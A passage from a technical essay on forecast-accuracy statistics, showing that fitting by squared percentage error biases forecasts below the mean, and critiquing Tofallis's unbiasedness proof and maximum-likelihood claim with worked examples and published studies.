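The gamma column is exactly 2c² until it reaches 100%, so it also gives the rule-of-thumb values. The families agree closely up to about c = 0.3. Above that they diverge because the result depends on how much probability lies near zero, and a gamma distribution has more there than a lognormal with the same mean and spread.

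The values of c in the lower rows are realistic. Weller and Crone's survey of manufacturers found an average error of 40%, which would put c near 0.5, since the standard deviation of bell-shaped errors is about 1.25 times their average absolute error. This conversion is rough because the manufacturers presumably divided by actual sales, not by the mean. At c = 0.5, a model fitted to squared percentage error would forecast between half and two-thirds of average demand. For company totals, c is often much smaller, so the bias may be only a percent or two and hard to notice among the other errors.

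For gamma outcomes with c = 0.5, f\* is half the mean, so forecasting the mean and forecasting zero have the same expected loss. When c is larger, forecasting zero has the lower expected loss.

### Outcomes near zero, and zero itself

The formula requires E[1/Y²] to be finite, which implies that E[1/Y] is finite too. Very small outcomes can make E[1/Y²] infinite, but very large ones can't, since their reciprocals are tiny.

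If Y follows a gamma distribution with shape k of 2 or less, it has so much probability close to zero that E[1/Y²] is infinite. Every positive forecast then has an infinite expected loss, while a forecast of zero has a loss of 1, so zero minimises the expected loss. This includes the exponential distribution (k = 1), a textbook model for waiting times. If the wait for a repair is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 hours, the forecast with the lowest expected squared percentage error is zero hours.

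Gneiting's simulated asset price belongs to this class, with k = ½, so even absolute percentage error, without squaring, has an infinite expected value for any positive forecast. Gneiting also scored a forecaster who knew in advance which error measure would be used and issued the number that minimised it. Under absolute percentage error, that forecaster issued 0.0000000001 every day and had an average score of 1.00, while the statistician, who forecast the true mean, averaged about 258,000.

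A forecast fitted to such data stays above zero, because any finite set of positive actuals gives a finite sum of 1/y². But the smallest actual so far dominates that sum, so as the data grow and smaller actuals appear, the fitted forecast drifts down towards zero and its bias gets worse.

Real sales often have a natural minimum, such as one unit. In that case f\* cannot be below the minimum, but it can still be far below the mean. Suppose the running example also has a 1% chance that demand is 1, perhaps because of a delivery failure, with the other 99% split equally between 50 and 150. The mean falls only from 100 to 99, but the best forecast falls from 60 to 2.3, because the delivery failure has a probability of about 98% after reweighting. A few data errors, such as typing 1 instead of 100, can lower the forecast in the same way.

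The loss, like MAPE, is undefined when the actual is exactly zero, and Hyndman and Koehler warn in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that such failures occur in ordinary situations. If the loss in that case were instead defined as infinite for any positive forecast and zero for a forecast of zero, the best forecast would be zero whenever demand had any chance of being zero.

One tempting repair is to add a constant to every actual before fitting and subtract it from the forecast afterwards. The answer then depends on the constant. Suppose demand is 0 or 100 with equal chances, so the mean is 50:

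| Constant added | Best forecast after subtracting it again |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 45.2 |

Adding a larger constant to demand makes c smaller, so the percentage errors become nearly proportional to errors in original units and the forecast moves closer to the mean. Tofallis points out that percentage errors make sense only on a scale with a true zero, and gives temperature as a comparison: the same warming is a different percentage change in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. Adding 1,000 to demand also moves the zero.

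### Too low on average, but not always too low most of the time

The proof shows that the forecast is too low on average, but it doesn't guarantee how often the forecast is too low. A check that counts how many forecasts are too high or too low, instead of adding up the errors, can therefore suggest the wrong direction of bias.

Suppose demand is 10 with probability 0.51 and 1,000 with probability 0.49. The mean is 495.1. The formula gives

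f\* = (0.51/10 + 0.49/1,000) / (0.51/10² + 0.49/1,000²) = 0.05149/0.00510049 ≈ 10.1.

This forecast is too high 51% of the time, but only by a tenth of a unit. The other 49% of the time it is too low by nearly 990 units, so its bias is about −485 units, roughly as bad as a bias can be for this product.

The imbalance can be much more extreme. If demand is 10 with probability 0.99 and 1,000 otherwise, the best forecast by squared percentage error is about 10.001, which is too high on 99 days out of 100 even though it is only about half the mean of 19.9. In the delivery-failure example, the forecast of 2.3 is instead too low on 99 days out of 100. The average forecast is below the average actual whatever the share of underforecasts.

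The outcomes in these examples fall in separate clumps. With smoother distributions, underforecasts usually are more common than overforecasts. The probability that a lognormal outcome exceeds f\* equals the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −1.5σ, which is always more than half. It is 56% when c is 0.1, 76% when c is 0.5 and 89% when c is 1.

Counting how often forecasts are too high is just as unreliable for judging forecasts of the mean. For a lognormal outcome with c = 0.5, a forecast equal to the mean is too high about 59% of the time, because a few very large values pull the mean above the median. A manager who saw only that figure might ask for lower forecasts, even though the current ones have zero bias.

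## Fitting a regression line to percentage errors

The formula for f\* assumes that the forecaster knows the distribution of outcomes, but in practice a forecaster has past data and a model with several coefficients, such as the ice cream shop's a + b × temperature. *Percentage least squares* chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared percentage errors. If the model can match f\* at every temperature, the fitted line settles at f\*, which is below average sales at each temperature.

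### The formula and a shortcut

Tofallis derives the coefficients much as a textbook derives ordinary least squares. Put the predictors in a table X with one row per observation, a column of ones for the intercept and a column for each predictor. Let y be the column of actuals and b the column of coefficients, so that Xb is the column of forecasts. Let D be a square table with 1/y for each observation on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by D divides each row by its own actual, so the percentage errors are DXb − Dy. The sum of their squares is smallest at

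b = (XᵀD²X)⁻¹XᵀD²y,

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing. Ordinary least squares has the same formula without the D²: b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The solution is unique unless one column of DX is a combination of the others. For a straight line, the slope is

b = (Σ1/y² × Σx/y − Σx/y² × Σ1/y) / (Σ1/y² × Σx²/y² − (Σx/y²)²)

and the intercept is (Σ1/y − bΣx/y²)/Σ1/y². With no predictor, the intercept reduces to Σ(1/y)/Σ(1/y²), the forecast of the one-coefficient model.

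Nobody needs to program this, because there is a shortcut. Take the model y = a + bx + error and divide every term by y:

1 = a(1/y) + b(x/y) + error/y.

Fitting a line to squared percentage errors is an ordinary regression in which the outcome is always 1 and the two predictors are 1/y and x/y. A spreadsheet can fit it with the intercept switched off, and the residuals are the percentage errors.

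Suppose the ice cream shop has four weeks of data, two at 10 degrees and two at 20 degrees:

| Temperature | Sales | New outcome | 1 ÷ sales | Temperature ÷ sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 150 | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 300 | 1 | 0.0033 | 0.067 |

Regressing the column of ones on the last two columns gives a = 0 and b = 6, so the line forecasts 60 at 10 degrees and 120 at 20 degrees. Ordinary least squares gives a = 0 and b = 10, so it forecasts 100 and 200, the averages at each temperature. The slope of the line fitted to percentage errors is 40% lower.

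Several fields seem to have arrived at this method separately. Tofallis credits two earlier papers. Saez and Rittmann tested the method on simulated data in a water research journal article in 1992, and Ferreira, Caramelo and Chhabra expressed the coefficients as ratios of determinants in 2000 for a problem in fluid mechanics. He thought his more compact formula was new. Lockhart and Navaratna (2019), in *On comparison of estimators for proportional error nonlinear regression models*, found the method in the literature on dating sediments by the light they give off when heated, and named it "data weighted least squares". Twelve years after Tofallis published the shortcut, Li and colleagues proposed it again as a new kind of data normalization.

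### What the fitted errors add up to

Raising the intercept raises every forecast by the same amount. At the best intercept, a tiny change in either direction must leave the total loss unchanged, which gives a condition that the errors have to satisfy. For ordinary least squares with an intercept, the condition is

Σ(f − y) = 0,

so the forecasts add up to exactly the same total as the actuals. For percentage least squares, it is

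Σ(f − y)/y² = 0.

Here the errors balance only after division by the squared actual, and nothing holds their plain sum at zero. The four weeks of ice cream sales satisfy both conditions:

| Sales | Least squares forecast | Error | Percentage least squares forecast | Error | Error ÷ sales² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | +50 | 60 | +10 | +0.004 |
| 150 | 100 | −50 | 60 | −90 | −0.004 |
| 100 | 200 | +100 | 120 | +20 | +0.002 |
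| 300 | 200 | −100 | 120 | −180 | −0.002 |
| **Total: 600** | 600 | 0 | 360 | −240 | 0 |

An overforecast of 10 in a week with sales of 50 cancels an underforecast of 90 in a week with sales of 150.

The fit also satisfies a second condition, which Tofallis gives but does not pursue. Write q for the forecast divided by the actual. Scaling all the coefficients up or down together must also leave the loss unchanged, so Σq(1 − q) = 0, and a line of algebra turns this into

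average of (1 − q) = average of (1 − q)².

On the data used to fit them, percentage least squares forecasts are too low, with an average percentage shortfall equal to their average squared percentage error. The same is true of f\* for a known distribution. In the ice cream example, both averages are 0.20.

There is no such guarantee for the total in units. If the outcomes are uncertain and the model has the right shape, the total comes out too low in the long run. A model with the wrong shape adds errors that can raise or lower the total. For example, sales of 10, 40 and 70 at x = 1, 5 and 10 lie on a curve that flattens, with no noise. The line fitted to squared percentage error forecasts about 10.1, 37.9 and 72.8. The total is 0.8 too high because the line overshoots where the curve has flattened, and the large actual there gets little weight.

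### Why these weights are different

Dividing each squared error by y² before summing is a form of *weighted least squares*, in which some observations count for more than others. *A Percentile-Focused Regression Method for Applied Data with Irregular Error Structures* (2026) explains that weighting is usually used when some observations are noisier than others. Ordinary least squares is still unbiased in that case but uses the data inefficiently, and weighting each observation by the inverse of its error variance gives the more reliable ones more influence.

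Suppose the shop's sales vary little in winter and a lot in summer. Standard weighting would give every winter week a high weight and every summer week a low one. Two summer weeks with the same forecast get the same weight, whether sales turned out high or low, so errors above and below the line still cancel and the line stays at the mean.

Percentage least squares weights each observation according to its actual outcome. If a week's sales could have been 50 or 150, the week gets nine times as much weight when they are 50, even though the observation is no more reliable. Observations that are low by chance therefore get more weight than those that are high by chance. Tofallis remarks that the weights, "unusually", depend on the dependent variable, and he considers this convenient because the analyst no longer has to work out which predictor drives the variance. But this dependence also biases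 the forecasts downward.

Physicists and astronomers know this problem from counting experiments, where the variance of a count equals its expected value and each count is commonly weighted by 1/y. The paper on *Imfit* (2014), a program for fitting models to images of galaxies, explains that pixels that fluctuate downward get more weight than pixels that fluctuate upward by a similar amount, so the best-fitting model is too faint. *Application of the Iterated Weighted Least-Squares Fit to counting experiments* (2018) attributes the bias to replacing the unknown variance with an estimate, not to the skewed distribution of small counts, which people often blame. Weights of 1/y bias the forecast downward less than weights of 1/y². For demand of 50 or 150, they give a forecast of 75, the harmonic mean, instead of 60.

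Nørrelykke and Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Power spectrum analysis with least-squares fitting*, turn this into a general test. If the weights don't depend on the fitted coefficients, the fit is unbiased exactly when the weights and the data are uncorrelated. Standard weights pass, because they are the same whatever the outcome. Weights of 1/y² fail by construction. (Weights can also come from the forecast, as in the "relative weighting" option of the statistics software company GraphPad, but those have a bias of their own in the other direction.)

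Gneiting's proof about weighted losses covers weights that depend on the actual value. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves that some weights based on the predictions can also mislead people who use them to judge forecasts of the mean.

### Eighteen industries

Tofallis illustrates the method with sales and research spending for 18 US industries, originally from Business Week, in millions of dollars. Sales run from 6,375 to 293,543. Ordinary least squares gives

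Sales = 43,942 + 15.00 × R&D,

with a MAPE of 105%, which is worse than forecasting zero for every industry. Percentage least squares gives

Sales = 8,817 + 17.88 × R&D,

with a MAPE of 38.5%. (He also regressed the logarithm of sales on research spending, which many analysts suggest for reducing percentage errors, and that gave 76%.) On the criterion he chose, the improvement is large.

Tofallis does not check the totals, but his table has enough data to do so. The forecasts below are new calculations from his data and rounded coefficients.

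| R&D | Actual sales | Least squares forecast | Error | Percentage least squares forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 | 6,375 | 44,880 | +604% | 9,935 | +56% |
| 92.9 | 11,626 | 45,336 | +290% | 10,478 | −10% |
| 178.3 | 14,655 | 46,617 | +218% | 12,005 | −18% |
| 258.4 | 21,869 | 47,818 | +119% | 13,437 | −39% |
| 494.7 | 26,408 | 51,363 | +94% | 17,662 | −33% |
| 1,083.0 | 32,406 | 60,187 | +86% | 28,181 | −13% |
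| 1,620.6 | 35,108 | 68,251 | +94% | 37,793 | +8% |
| 421.7 | 40,295 | 50,268 | +25% | 16,357 | −59% |
| 509.2 | 70,762 | 51,580 | −27% | 17,921 | −75% |
| 6,620.1 | 80,553 | 143,244 | +78% | 127,184 | +58% |
| 3,918.6 | 95,294 | 102,721 | +8% | 78,882 | −17% |
| 1,595.3 | 101,314 | 67,872 | −33% | 37,341 | −63% |
| 6,107.5 | 116,141 | 135,555 | +17% | 118,019 | +2% |
| 4,454.1 | 122,316 | 110,754 | −9% | 88,456 | −28% |
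| 3,163.8 | 141,650 | 91,399 | −35% | 65,386 | −54% |
| 13,210.7 | 175,026 | 242,103 | +38% | 245,024 | +40% |
| 1,703.8 | 230,614 | 69,499 | −70% | 39,281 | −83% |
| 9,528.2 | 293,543 | 186,865 | −36% | 179,181 | −39% |
| **Total** | **1,615,955** | **1,616,307** | | **1,142,524** | |

The least squares forecasts add up to the actual total, apart from a rounding difference of 352. The percentage forecasts add up to 1,142,524, which is about $473 billion (29%) too low. Thirteen of the 18 percentage forecasts are below the actual values. The least squares line is too high for 12 industries, but a few large underforecasts offset these errors.

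Although the percentage line has a much lower MAPE, it is closer to actual sales than the least squares line for nine industries and further away for the other nine. Most of the improvement in MAPE comes from the smallest industries, where the least squares line is far too high. The percentage line also has a slightly smaller average absolute error, about 40,200 against 42,500, so someone who wants a rough idea of a typical industry's sales might well prefer it. It is not suitable for estimating the total sales of all 18 industries.

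A fit can be "balanced" and still miss by $473 billion because the weights are so uneven. The smallest industry has 57% of the total weight, the three smallest have 85%, and the smallest counts 2,120 times as much as the largest. The percentage line overforecasts the smallest industry by only 3,560, but that error makes up 88% of all the overforecasts after weighting. With these weights, the five overforecasts balance underforecasts totaling about 598,000.

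The bias is easy to miss in the coefficients because the percentage line has a steeper slope than the least squares line, 17.88 compared with 15.00. But the percentage line starts so much lower that it stays below the least squares line until research spending reaches about 12,200, and only one industry spends more than that. A least squares line always passes through the averages of the predictor and the outcome, here research spending of 3,057 and sales of 89,775. The percentage line passes through their weighted averages, 233 and 12,980, and forecasts sales of about 63,500 at research spending of 3,057.

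Not all of the 29% is the effect of uncertainty, because a straight line may be the wrong shape for these data, and 18 industries are too few to separate the two causes. The second condition does hold, as it must: the average shortfall is 20.4% of the actual, and the average squared percentage error is 0.204. (Tofallis also gives a short proof that the coefficients are unbiased, which is hard to square with these totals and needs its own discussion.)

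### Better predictors help and more data does not

The shortfall depends on how much variation the predictors leave unexplained. Without research spending as a predictor, percentage least squares would forecast 12,980 for each of the 18 industries, 86% below their average of 89,775. Adding that predictor reduces the shortfall to 29%. If a predictor determined sales exactly and the model had the right shape, both methods would give the same line, with no bias.

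Li and colleagues simulated demand at 100 prices between 1 and 50, with average demand of 1,200 − 10 × price and bell-shaped noise of varying spread. When the noise had a standard deviation of 10, the two fitted lines were nearly the same. At 200, the percentage line was visibly too low. This is consistent with the formulas for small spread, which imply that the shortfall should be around a fifth of a unit at a standard deviation of 10. At 200, it should be roughly 70 units at the lowest price and 120 at the highest, where average demand is lower and the same noise is a larger share of it. The percentage line is therefore lower and steeper than the true one, so it exaggerates how much demand falls when the price goes up.

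If the noise is multiplicative, the bias scales the whole line down by the same factor, as in the ice cream example. Lockhart and Navaratna find that when the noise is small, with relative standard deviation σ, the level of the fitted curve drops by about 2σ² in large samples, which matches the approximation mean × (1 − 2c²). This hardly matters in careful laboratory work. In their sediment data σ is about 3.5%, so the expected drop is about a quarter of one percent. The estimated maximum light intensity was 142,500 by fitting to percentage errors and 142,800 by a method that takes its weights from the fitted curve.

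Collecting more data does not remove the bias, and at first it makes the bias worse. Suppose a forecaster fits the one-coefficient model to a few past weeks in which demand was equally likely to be 50 or 150. With one week of data, the fitted forecast is simply that week's demand, which is 100 on average. With two weeks, there are four equally likely histories: 50 and 50, which gives a forecast of 50; one of each, in either order, which gives 60; and 150 and 150, which gives 150. The average is 80. Carrying on in the same way:

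| Weeks of data | Average fitted forecast, squared percentage error | Average fitted forecast, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 71.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 61.8 | 100 |
| 100 | 60.1 | 100 |

The bias comes from giving low outcomes more weight than high ones, so it can't arise with a single observation. In Lockhart and Navaratna's formula for a model with one coefficient and n observations, the bias as a share of the true value is −2σ²(1 − 1/n), which is zero for one observation and approaches −2σ² as n grows. They conclude that the estimates do not converge to the true values when the sample grows and the noise stays the same.

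Nørrelykke and Flyvbjerg reach the same conclusion for optical tweezers, which hold a microscopic bead in a laser beam. To calibrate the instrument, physicists fit a curve to the bead's power spectrum, a record of how strongly it jiggles at each frequency. They first average n spectra to reduce the noise, and often divide each point's error by its measured value. The noise follows a gamma distribution with shape n, so the fitted level converges to (n − 2)/n of the true one, as the gamma formula gives. Averaging 16 spectra makes the level 12.5% too low, however many frequencies the spectrum covers. Nørrelykke and Flyvbjerg put the bias in typical calibrations at 10–20%. The bias changes only the height of the curve, so it doesn't affect the frequency at which the spectrum bends.

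Equal weights removed the bias in their simulations but typically made the random errors two to ten times as large, because noisy points then counted as much as precise ones. With little data, the weighted fit may well come closer to the truth despite its bias. As the data grow, though, the random errors shrink while the bias remains.

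## Whether percentage least squares can be unbiased

Tofallis offers a short proof that the coefficients of percentage least squares are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true values over many samples. He also argues that they are maximum likelihood estimates when percentage errors follow a bell curve. Bias is one of his reasons for rejecting the alternative of dividing each error by the forecast. Both arguments are wrong, and an example with only two weeks of data is enough to show that the proof fails.

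### The proof

The proof starts from a model with multiplicative noise,

y = Xβu,

where Xβ is the true line and u is a random factor that averages 1. In a week when u is 0.5, sales are half the value on the line. The argument then has three steps.

1. Put Xβu in place of y in the coefficient formula. This gives b = (XᵀD²X)⁻¹XᵀD²Xβu.
2. XᵀD²X now stands next to its own inverse, so the two cancel and leave b = βu.
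3. Since u is independent of β, the average of βu is β times the average of u, which is β.

The cancellation in step 2 works only if u is a single number that applies to every observation. Real data have a different u each week. To write that down correctly, put the noise factors on the diagonal of a square table U, so that y = UXβ. The formula becomes

b = (XᵀD²X)⁻¹XᵀD²UXβ,

and U sits between D² and X, so nothing cancels.

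Step 3 relies on u being independent of β, which is always true because β is fixed. But the proof requires u to be independent of the weights in D, and those weights are 1/y, which depends on u. If the forecaster had fixed the weights before seeing any sales, averaging would replace every entry on the diagonal of U with 1, and the terms would cancel. That is the usual, valid proof for weighted least squares.

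In the running example β is 100 and u is 0.5 or 1.5. Suppose demand is 50 one week and 150 the next. According to step 2 the fitted constant should be 100u, which is 50 or 150, but it is 60. Over all possible pairs of weeks it averages 80, as calculated earlier, but the proof requires 100.

The proof would also show that any other weights give an unbiased fit, because its algebra never uses the fact that the weights are 1/y². Weights of y², for example, favour the high outcomes, and the fitted constant then tends to 140. If all these fits were unbiased, the same product would need a mean of 60, 100 and 140 at once, which is impossible.

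The conclusion that percentage least squares is unbiased is true for a single week of data and for any model with as many coefficients as observations. A straight line fitted to one week at 10 degrees and one at 20 degrees passes through both points whatever the weights are, so its coefficients are unbiased. Bias can appear only with three or more weeks, when the line may not pass through every point.

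### Noise that averages 1 both ways

Tofallis wants u to average 1, so that average sales lie on the true line. For the likelihood argument, he also assumes that the relative error, which is 1 − 1/u at the true line, averages zero, so 1/u must average 1 as well.

The averages of u and 1/u can both be 1 only if there is no noise. The harmonic mean of a positive quantity that varies is below its arithmetic mean (a case of Jensen's inequality), so when u varies and averages 1, 1/u averages more than 1. In the running example, u averages 1, but 1/u is either 2 or 0.667 and averages 1.33.

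So the model must assume either that u averages 1 or that 1/u averages 1. Under the first assumption, the line is the mean, and forecasts on the true line have a positive average percentage error, +33% in the running example. Under the second, the line is the harmonic mean of the outcomes, and average sales lie above it. With 10% noise the two lines are about 1% apart, which may be why the conflict between the assumptions is easy to miss. With 20% noise the gap is about 4%.

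The bell curve also gives some probability to values of 1/u near and below zero. Values near zero make u so large that it has no finite mean, and negative values make sales negative. The paper's appendix plots the implied distribution of outcomes for standard deviations of 20% and 40%. At 40%, about one outcome in 160 would be negative, although the method requires positive actual values.

### The missing factor in the likelihood

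Maximum likelihood means choosing the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. Here μ is the value on the line, and v = μ/y is the forecast divided by the actual. Tofallis assumes that v follows a bell curve centred on 1 with standard deviation σ. The probability of a set of v's is then highest when the sum of (v − 1)² is smallest, and that sum is the total squared percentage error.

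But the data are sales, not values of v. Since v contains the forecast, changing the coefficients changes the v's, and the calculation ends up comparing the probabilities of different sets of numbers. To get the probability density of sales, one has to multiply the density of v by the rate at which v changes with y, which is μ/y². The paper's own appendix does this and arrives at

density of y = μ / (y²σ√(2π)) × exp(−(1 − μ/y)² / (2σ²)).

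The 1/y² is the same whatever the coefficients are, so dropping it is harmless. Dropping μ is not, and the log likelihood in the main text, equation (9), leaves it out. With μ restored, the quantity to minimise, summed over the observations, is

(μ/y − 1)²/(2σ²) + ln σ − ln μ.

The last term gets smaller as the forecast rises, so it pushes the fit upward.

If the forecast is a constant μ and μ/y follows a bell curve around 1, then 1/y follows a bell curve around 1/μ. When the spread is unknown, the maximum likelihood estimate of a bell curve's centre is the plain average, so the estimate of 1/μ is the average of 1/y, and the estimate of μ is the harmonic mean of the y values. In the running example this is 75, compared with 60 from percentage least squares. For the ice cream shop, the maximum likelihood line forecasts 75 at 10 degrees and 150 at 20 degrees, while percentage least squares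 forecasts 60 and 120. More generally, the percentage errors of the maximum likelihood line average zero.

For 100 weeks of demand, half at 50 and half at 150, a forecast of 75 makes the data about 70,000 times as probable as a forecast of 60 does, when each forecast is given the σ that maximizes its likelihood. A forecast of 100, the mean, makes the data exactly as probable as a forecast of 60 does.

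Percentage least squares also gives a fit below the line that this noise model defines. Even if v has mean 1 and standard deviation σ, the fitted constant converges to μ/(1 + σ²), which is 4% below μ when σ is 20% and 14% below when σ is 40%. Here μ is the harmonic mean, which is already below the arithmetic mean, so the shortfall from the arithmetic mean is larger.

Tofallis asked whether any distribution makes his estimates maximum likelihood estimates. *Least Product Relative Error Estimation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2013) gives a general recipe for matching a noise distribution to a loss based on relative errors: the density of the noise factor u should be proportional to exp(−loss)/u. Under squared percentage error, the loss from an underforecast never exceeds 1, however large u becomes, so the density shrinks only as fast as 1/u. The area under such a curve is infinite, so no scaling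 can make the probabilities add up to 1, and the recipe produces no valid distribution for this loss.

There appears to be no published correction or reply. The abstract on the journal's page for Tofallis's article still includes the maximum likelihood claim. Tofallis's 2007 working paper contains the same proof and equation, so neither mistake arose in typesetting.

### Simulations with known answers

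The best evidence that percentage least squares can be unbiased comes from Saez and Rittmann's 1992 simulations. They generated data from a known model in which the noise was a constant percentage of the expected value, then tried to recover the coefficients. Tofallis reports that the 90% confidence regions from percentage least squares were approximately centred on the true values, while those from ordinary least squares were much larger, were not centred on the true values, and sometimes missed them.

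The result depends on the size of the noise, which Tofallis does not give. For a single fitted level and modest noise σ, the bias is about 2σ². With n observations, the random error is about σ/√n, so a 90% confidence interval extends about 1.645σ/√n on either side. When the noise is small, it takes a lot of data to detect the bias.

| Noise (σ) | Approximate bias | Observations needed before the bias equals half the width of a 90% interval |
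|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | about 270 |
| 10% | 2% | about 68 |
| 20% | 8% | about 17 |

With 20 observations and 5% noise, the interval would be off-centre by only about a quarter of its half-width, which could fairly be called approximately centred. So the simulations are compatible with the bias if the noise was small. The comparison with ordinary least squares may also be right, but it doesn't show whether percentage least squares is biased. On such data the coefficients from ordinary least squares are unbiased but vary widely, and the standard formulas for confidence regions no longer apply.

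Macdonald and Thompson (1991), in *Strongly Heteroscedastic Nonlinear Regression*, simulated data with a known noise level. They took 31 points, with values from about 1 to 22,000, on an exponential growth curve with a starting level and a growth rate, added 20% noise, and repeated this at least 200,000 times. When they weighted each point by its measured value, which is percentage least squares, the starting level came out 8.7% too low on average with bell-shaped noise and 8.0% too low with uniform noise. The formula for f\* gives 8.2% for uniform noise of that spread. The growth rate was off by only 0.2%.

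As with the optical tweezers, the bias is in the level of the curve. A researcher interested in a rate or an exponent might get good estimates from percentage least squares and conclude that the method is unbiased in general. When Macdonald and Thompson used a likelihood-based method that took the weights from the fitted curve instead of the data, the error in the starting level fell to about 0.2%.

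They call weights based on the measured values inappropriate, because the noise depends on the true value and the measured value contains noise. One of them had used such weights in earlier work because weights that stay fixed during the search make the program simpler. They also say that proportional errors in the physical sciences rarely exceed 15%. At that level the bias is at most about 4.5%, so a method can be well regarded in laboratories and still do badly on retail sales.

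### What the estimates are consistent for

Khoshgoftaar, Bhattacharyya and Richardson (1992), in *Predicting Software Errors, During Development, Using Nonlinear Regression Models*, compared four ways of fitting models that predict the number of faults in software. Percentage least squares (they call it relative least squares) did well in their two examples. But they judged it by average relative error, which favours low forecasts, so their result is not evidence that the forecasts were right on average.

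Their theorem is a more serious objection. It gives conditions under which the method is strongly consistent, meaning that the coefficients converge to the true values with probability 1 as the sample grows. Tofallis presents these conditions as mild. The errors must be independent, the expected loss must be finite, and the coefficients must come from a bounded range that includes its end points. He listed consistency among the method's merits in his 2007 abstract, but not in the published one.

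The running example meets all three conditions. The weeks are independent, the expected squared percentage error of any forecast is finite, and the search can be limited to forecasts between 1 and 1,000. Yet the fitted constant converges to 60, not to the mean. The conditions can therefore guarantee convergence only to the forecast with the lowest expected loss. Either the theorem has a further condition on the noise that Tofallis's list omits, or its "true value" means something other than the mean.

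Chen and colleagues state such a condition for their own method, which multiplies the error relative to the actual by the error relative to the forecast. Their estimates converge to the true coefficients if u and 1/u have the same average. They point out that the data can't determine the intercept of a multiplicative model without some assumption about the noise, because doubling the curve and halving every noise factor leaves the data unchanged. Percentage least squares instead requires 1/u and 1/u² to have the same average. Noise that averages 1 can't satisfy this condition, because the first average divided by the second is f\* for u, which is always below the mean of u and so below 1.

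*Inconsistent M-Estimators* (Bhattacharyya, Khoshgoftaar and Richardson, 1992) gives conditions under which no consistent estimator exists within a broad class, with a software engineering example in which ordinary least squares fails under multiplicative noise. *Strong Consistency In Nonlinear-Regression With Multiplicative Error* (Bhattacharyya, Otsuka and Richardson) gives conditions under which least squares and least absolute value do converge under such noise. Neither paper settles whether percentage least squares is consistent, but in both, consistency depends on the noise.

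The theorem and the bias are compatible, as relabelling the running example shows. Demand of 50 or 150 is usually described as 100 times a factor of 0.5 or 1.5, but it can equally be described as 60 times a factor of 0.833 or 2.5. The reciprocals of the second pair of factors, 1.2 and 0.4, average 0.8, and so do their squares, 1.44 and 0.16. The theorem's condition therefore holds, and percentage least squares is consistent for a "true value" of 60. But the noise factor now averages 1.67, so a planner who wants average demand has to multiply the fitted 60 by 1.67 to get 100.

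## The same model fitted by squared error and by squared percentage error

Eighteen industries are too few to show how the two losses compare on new data. Li and colleagues had thousands of rows, drawn from a shoe retailer's records and two public datasets. They fitted the same kind of sales model with each loss, then tested the forecasts on data they had not used for fitting. Below, the *squared-error fit* minimises squared error in original units and the *percentage fit* minimises squared percentage error.

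### Shoes, grades and forest fires

The retailer sells women's shoes in Singapore. It orders each new shoe about six months before launch and takes it off the shelves after eleven weeks, so it needs a forecast of eleven weeks' sales before it has sold any. Li and colleagues forecast those sales for each size and colour at each store. Their data cover three classes of shoe with masked names, 69-y6 (4,984 training rows), p-1 (6,222) and x-9w (5,526). Each class also has between 1,179 and 1,824 test rows, which cover shoes launched later.

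The model is

forecast = exp(b₀ + effects of the shoe's attributes + effects of pairs of attributes),

where exp is the exponential function. Forecasts are therefore always positive, and each effect multiplies sales instead of adding to them. The data had 45 attributes, such as colour, heel height, designer and discount, which makes 990 possible pairs. The model gives each attribute value, such as "red", a short list of numbers and calculates the effect of a pair from the two lists. It can therefore estimate the effect of a red high heel even if the training data contains none.

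The two fits differ in more than their loss, because attributes were selected separately for each. A search procedure added attributes or pairs of attributes step by step and kept those that improved forecasts on held-out parts of the training data. It judged improvement by average absolute error for the squared-error fit and by MAPE for the percentage fit. The same two measures were used for testing, so some of each fit's success on the matching measure may come from the choice of attributes and not from the loss.

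The public data come from an archive at the University of California, Irvine. *Student Performance* (2014) holds records from two Portuguese schools. Li and colleagues used it to predict final grades, on a scale of 0 to 20, for 395 students of mathematics and 649 of Portuguese. *Forest Fires* (2008) covers 517 fires in Portugal, with the area burned as the outcome and mostly weather readings as predictors. The archive describes it as a difficult regression task.

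### How many forecasts were too low

Li and colleagues calculated the share of training points whose fitted value was below the actual value. They also calculated the square of the largest actual value divided by the smallest, which matters for their theorem.

| Dataset | Too low, percentage fit | Too low, squared-error fit | (Largest ÷ smallest actual)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes, 69-y6 | 53% | 42% | 400 |
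| Shoes, p-1 | 64% | 48% | 1,300 |
| Shoes, x-9w | 62% | 46% | 2,300 |
| Portuguese grades | 85% | 52% | 36,100 |
| Mathematics grades | 82% | 46% | 40,000 |
| Forest fires | 93% | 45% | 1.09 billion |

In every dataset, forecasts were too low more often when the model was fitted by squared percentage error than when it was fitted by squared error, by 11 to 48 percentage points. The formula for f\* predicts a difference in this direction, and here it appeared in a flexible model with real data.

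The share of forecasts that are too low doesn't measure the average shortfall, though. When outcomes fall in clumps, forecasts can be too low more than half the time and still be too high on average. For the shoes, the shares can be turned into a rough estimate of the shortfall. The percentage fit's MAPE on test data was about 5%, so if its errors were bell-shaped, their standard deviation was about 6% or 7% of sales. Forecasts that are too low 53%, 64% and 62% of the time would then be about 0.4%, 2.5% and 2.1% below the middle of the outcomes. So a retailer with this model would lose little by using the percentage fit.

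Few retailers forecast new products that well. The best earlier result that Li and colleagues cite for a single new product is a MAPE of 16.2%. That implies a standard deviation near 20%, for which the formula for f\* gives a shortfall of about 8%.

The squared-error fit's shares, 42% to 52%, don't prove that its forecasts were right on average either. Changing b₀ in an exponential model scales all the forecasts together, so the squared-error fit satisfies Σf(f − y) = 0 instead of Σ(f − y) = 0. Its forecasts therefore need not add up to exactly the same total as the training data, whereas those from a straight line with an intercept, fitted the same way, would.

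### Accuracy on new data

On the test data, each fit usually scored best on the measure closest to the loss it was fitted to. The shoe results below are for individual stores and for the whole chain. For the chain, Li and colleagues added up the store forecasts to get the quantity to buy.

| Dataset | MAPE, percentage fit | MAPE, squared-error fit | Average absolute error, percentage fit | Average absolute error, squared-error fit |
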